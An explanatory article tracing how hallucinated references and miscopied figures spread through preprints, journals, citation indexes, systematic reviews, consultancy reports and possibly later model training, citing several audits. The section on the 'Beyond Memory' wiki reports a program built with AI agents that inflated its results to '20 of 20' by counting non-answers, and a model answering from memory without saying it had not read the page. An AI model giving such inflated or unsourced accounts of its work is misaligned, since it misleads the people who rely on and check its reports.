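Checking numbers only at the end can miss errors that affected what was left out. The researcher whose wiki ranks the heart failure drug last might decide not to write about it, and would never open the paper that shows the ranking is wrong. The numbers behind a ranking or a decision to exclude a study therefore need checking too, even if they won't appear in the finished text.

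## How wrong numbers spread through published papers and shared records

Suppose the researcher's wiki gives the heart failure trial's hazard ratio as 0.87 instead of 0.78, and the researcher copies the wrong number into a review article. The researcher posts the draft on a preprint server, a journal publishes the article, and search engines index it. Other authors cite it, and a committee writing a treatment guideline may read it. At any of these steps, somebody could catch the mistake by checking the trial's paper.

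Almost all measurements of this process concern references to papers that don't exist. Numbers are much harder to check than these references, so wrong numbers probably get through at least as often, although this is an inference.

### Preprint servers and journals

Preprint servers check submissions only lightly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues write in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that an arXiv moderator may open the PDF if something in the title or abstract looks suspicious. Automated tools also flag odd features, such as an unusual bibliography, for a moderator to examine. Moderators don't normally go through the reference list, let alone compare numbers with the papers they came from.

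Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. They estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past moderation and appear on the site. Moderation stops the rest, probably in most cases because the paper had other faults. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, so these shares may have changed since August 2025.

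Journal editors and peer reviewers don't seem to remove many invented references. Zhao and colleagues found 9,245 preprints on bioRxiv with at least one reference they couldn't match to a real work. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, and the researchers could compare 2,241 with the published version. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions. Where a reference was gone, a reviewer may have objected to it, or the authors may just have shortened the list.

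The comparison leaves out the 5,253 preprints that were still unpublished by then. Journals may have rejected some of them because of their references, so peer review as a whole could stop more than 15%.

If both rates applied to the same papers, about two thirds of invented references would survive from submission to publication (0.788 × 0.853 = 0.67). This estimate is rough because one rate comes from arXiv and the other from bioRxiv.

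A journal's standing is only a weak guide to its rate of hallucinated references. In PubMed Central, the rate was clearly lower in the tenth of journals with the most highly cited papers and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. For the journals in between, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

*GhostCite* (2026), a large study of invalid citations, argues that reviewers can't realistically verify 30 to 50 references per paper. Checking the numbers against their original papers would take even longer, and reviewers would need access to all of those papers.

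### Index entries for papers that don't exist

Once a paper is online, citation indexes add the works in its reference list, and a work that doesn't exist can get an entry this way. In an audit by Zhao and colleagues, the share of references that had a Google Scholar entry but no actual paper rose steeply from mid-2024.

This doesn't show that authors are copying fake references from each other. The count includes entries that come from a single citing paper, so much of the rise could be newly invented references arriving in the index. Because of this risk, Zhao and colleagues accepted such an entry in their main audit only if it had at least three citations. There are individual cases of copying, such as the education paper that Tay traced, but nobody in these studies counted how many invented references gain a second citation.

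Tay also warns that a chatbot searching the web for a source could find an index entry for a paper that another chatbot invented, and take the entry as confirmation that the paper exists.

Some fake papers look more real than an index entry. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) studied the names that language models give to made-up experts and found that the models often reuse the same few. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its answers. Brzozowski and Chung then searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for papers from two journals that don't exist. They found 1,655 records, and the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although they hadn't searched for that name.

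The records list publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their DOIs date from March and April 2026, according to the DOI registry's own timestamps, which uploaders can't change. All 1,655 DOIs are real and active, so a reader who tested a link would reach a record that looked like a paper.

As of May 2026, the search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 fake papers, and they had not yet appeared in the "cited by" lists of real papers. Brzozowski and Chung say the infrastructure for contamination is already in place. That seems right, but they show only that fake papers are getting permanent identifiers, not that real authors are citing them.

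Fake papers can do damage through their reference lists, which raise the citation counts of the works they cite. People rely on these counts, for example when universities hire. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a conference submission that had been cited 91 times, all but four of them on preprint servers. The citing papers included 15 fake ones on the server SSRN whose listed authors did not exist. Ordinary hallucinated references can distort counts too. When Zhao and colleagues could match an author named in a hallucinated reference to a real person, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

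### Reviews and guidelines

Errors in review articles can spread further because guideline writers use reviews to find and weigh the evidence. Reviews also had a 57% higher rate of invented references in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, according to Practical Neurology.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of the invented references and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform care, but it gives no count. In the interview with 林, Topaz makes the slightly different point that authors keep citing the papers that contain the fakes. This is less serious because an author may have cited such a paper for something it got right. Topaz also told 林 that his team didn't follow patients and can't say how much harm the fakes have caused.

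The evidence is firmer for paper-mill articles. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* classed 17 of 299 systematic reviews as heavily contaminated, meaning they cited paper-mill articles at least three times. One cited 13 retracted paper-mill articles. Another of the 17 was cited in a January 2023 US federal rule that added uterine cancers to the official list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. The citation doesn't show that the fake studies influenced the decision.

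A paper-mill article is in one way more dangerous than an invented reference, because a reviewer can extract its made-up results and include them in a meta-analysis. An invented reference has no article behind it and so no results to extract, although the sentence that cites it may contain a number that others copy.

The closest parallel to a wrong hazard ratio comes from genetics and does not involve AI. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* found 712 papers that misidentified a DNA or RNA sequence. Like a wrong number, a wrong sequence appears in a real paper and looks the same as a correct one, so a reader can detect it only by checking it against another source.

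By March 2021 these papers had 17,183 citations on Google Scholar, or about 24 each, including some from clinical trials. Text-mining software had also added some of them to all five gene knowledge bases the researchers examined, with between one and 207 of the papers in each. Authors who cite such a paper haven't necessarily used the wrong sequence. But a program that collected hazard ratios from review articles in the same way would copy the 0.87 too.

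### How little gets corrected

The audit by Topaz and colleagues found that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. About 45 had a correction, retraction or other notice.

The 98.4% figure is so high partly because the papers were new. If PubMed Central added papers at a steady rate, roughly three quarters of the affected ones had appeared since January 2025. Many publishers probably learned of the problem only from the audit, so corrections should become more common. But Topaz told 林 that cleaning up the existing literature will be the hardest of his recommendations, because it is expensive, no institution is responsible for it, and researchers gain little from revisiting published work. He thinks publishers could immediately start checking references before peer review, since the technology exists and the obstacles are cost and habit.

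The gene papers suggest that time alone doesn't solve the problem. Journals had retracted 11 of the 712 (2%), and most of the retraction notices didn't mention the wrong sequences. The 2% slightly understates how often errors were addressed, because the researchers had left out papers whose authors had already corrected the sequence.

People often keep citing a paper even after it is retracted. *Continued use of retracted papers* collected 171,537 citations to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, about 22 each, although many of those citations came before the retraction. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* counts citations before and after retraction separately for 12 fake papers. Its text gives the share after retraction as 49.5%, but the counts in its table add up to 49 of 84, or 58%. All 14 citations to the most cited paper came after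 its retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction notice appeared.

Works that cite a retracted paper don't always mention the retraction, even when it is famous. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, examined 1,153 works that cite the 1998 paper claiming a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Most cite it critically, so they don't spread the claim, but many of the works published after the paper was retracted in 2010 don't mention the retraction.

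A single wrong hazard ratio would rarely justify a retraction. The journal would more likely publish a short correction, which is easier to miss. As in a personal wiki, correcting the review article would leave the 0.87 in every paper that had already copied it. None of these studies measured how often that happens with numbers.

### A team that could recheck its own figures

Research groups also share records that never go through a journal, and errors in these can be easier to correct if the group has kept enough detail. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a case from a project that used a version of Karpathy's LLM wiki.

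Two researchers and their AI coding agents were building a program that reads a manufacturer's website and answers a fixed list of 20 questions. Their wiki recorded that the program had answered all 20 for each of two manufacturers. One researcher then tested a newer version and noticed an answer that cited "Prior knowledge" as its source. The model had answered from memory because it couldn't read the page.

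This raised doubts about the earlier results. The researcher found that the program had counted any reply as an answer, even "not visible on this page". Searching the old answers for similar phrases gave much lower totals. The team then changed the program to stop counting such replies and reran both experiments.

| Experiment | Original claim | After the audit | New run with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
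| First manufacturer | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second manufacturer | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The new runs did better than the audited ones because the miscount had also made the program stop too early in the audited runs. Nearly every question was marked as answered, so the program stopped opening pages.

The audit was possible because the team had saved a summary of each run, with details for every question. If the wiki had kept only "20 of 20", the researcher would have had to run the old program again, on websites that might have changed. For an AI summary of a paper, the equivalent record would be the passage the model used for each number.

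The program had reported "20 of 20", but it was counting the wrong thing, so a link from the number to its source would not have exposed this error.

The wiki still contains the original claims beside the corrected ones, and its log shows who added each entry and with which AI tool. Saboia Moreira and Sweet prefer this to overwriting old claims because later readers can learn from the mistake. But a model searching the wiki could retrieve the incorrect 20 and miss the correction. To address this in another project, they added a note to the old page that points to the new one.

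The audit has limits. It removed answers that contained certain phrases, so it doesn't prove that the remaining 14 and 12 answers were right. The project's records are private, and Saboia Moreira and Sweet designed the wiki template they are assessing. The discovery also depended on luck, since the model's output happened to include the source of its answer.

Wikipedia has dealt with errors in shared records for much longer. A false statement in an article can get into a newspaper, and an editor may then cite the newspaper as the source for the article. Under Wikipedia's sourcing rules, editors should therefore not cite Wikipedia itself or publications that take their information from it. In August 2025 the English-language edition adopted a rule that lets administrators delete pages of unreviewed LLM output without the usual week of discussion. One sign they look for is references to works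 that don't exist. The rule covers whole pages, so it wouldn't remove one wrong hazard ratio from an otherwise sound article. An editor would have to check the number against the trial's paper. The page history would then show who had added it and when.

### Consultants' and government reports

Reports by consultancies and governments don't usually go through peer review, and several recent ones have contained wrong figures. In May 2026 the consultancy EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty points. According to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*, one investigation found that up to 60% of the report's references were hallucinated. The report's summary values the market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, of which $60 billion to $100 billion is unused, but later pages value the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

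If the summary is right, the later figure is misattributed, because it is the total but is presented as the size of one part. The hallucinated references make AI a likely cause, but a human author could have made the same mistake.

A $435,000 Deloitte report for Wellington City Council in New Zealand counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million, according to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026). The mayor, Andrew Little, claims that AI wrote "large chunks" of the report, but double counting is also a common human error. Deloitte stated in the small print that the report's assumptions needed validation and that readers should not rely on it for decisions, which left the checking to the council that had paid for it.

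A KPMG report on AI in business contained invented case studies. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, it made false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators use AI, and all four disputed them. GPTZero, which found the errors, says only five of the report's 45 citations accurately point to real sources, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*. GPTZero's chief executive warns of "secondary hallucinations", where people and AI systems repeat such claims because they trust the firm that published them. This is plausible, but GPTZero sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

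Correction outside academic publishing depends heavily on the client and the press. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a health report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. Deloitte acknowledged the errors and supplied an amended version, according to AB magazine. But *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that the watchdog considered the matter outside its powers. Internal emails show that Deloitte helped write the government's response to the original news story.

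A figure can stay in official use after a better one is available, even when AI had no part in producing it. For almost two years, British government departments repeated that AI could add £400 billion to the economy. Bot Mutiny's *UK £400bn AI Boost Figure Came From Google Report* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by WIRED, traces the figure to a 2023 consultancy report that Google had commissioned. It was an optimistic forecast, not an invented number. Ministers had a lower central estimate of £120 billion from at least November 2025, but an official agency was still publishing the old figure months later.

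### Whether later models learn the errors

Topaz told 林 that he worries most about a vicious circle in which new papers cite papers with fake references and developers train new models on all of them. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument, pointing out that developers often train models on the same open-access papers that the audit covered. *GhostCite* also raises the possibility, but none of the three measured it, so it remains a hypothesis for both references and study figures.

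The theory of hallucination suggests that later models would probably not reproduce most invented references, because models are bad at remembering facts that appear only once in their training text and most invented references presumably appear in one paper. A later model is also unlikely to learn the wrong 0.87 from one review article when the correct 0.78 appears in the trial's own paper, its abstract and any news coverage. The risk is greater for an obscure figure, such as a dropout rate, if a popular review miscopies it and later papers copy the review.

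Models can learn another model's inventions under the right conditions. Brzozowski and Chung began their work after finding "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in models that developers had trained further on text written by Claude. An older Claude model had used her as its standard fictional expert in five unrelated subjects, and the newly trained models had learned the name. But that training text probably mentioned her often, whereas an invented reference would be a tiny part of the scientific literature.

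The name Elena Vasquez later became less common, which doesn't fit a growing loop. It appeared in 66% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 and 10% from the newer Claude Opus 4.7. This isn't a proper test either, because Brzozowski and Chung used only 30 prompts per model and think the developer deliberately suppressed the name. Such names also began to surge on the academic network ResearchGate only in December 2025, probably too late to affect most of the models they tested.

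A direct test would start with invented references or miscopied study figures that appear in several published papers. Researchers could switch off web search and ask about them in models trained before and after those papers appeared. If only the later models repeated the errors, training would be the likely cause. With search switched on, a model could repeat an error without retraining by finding one of the papers.
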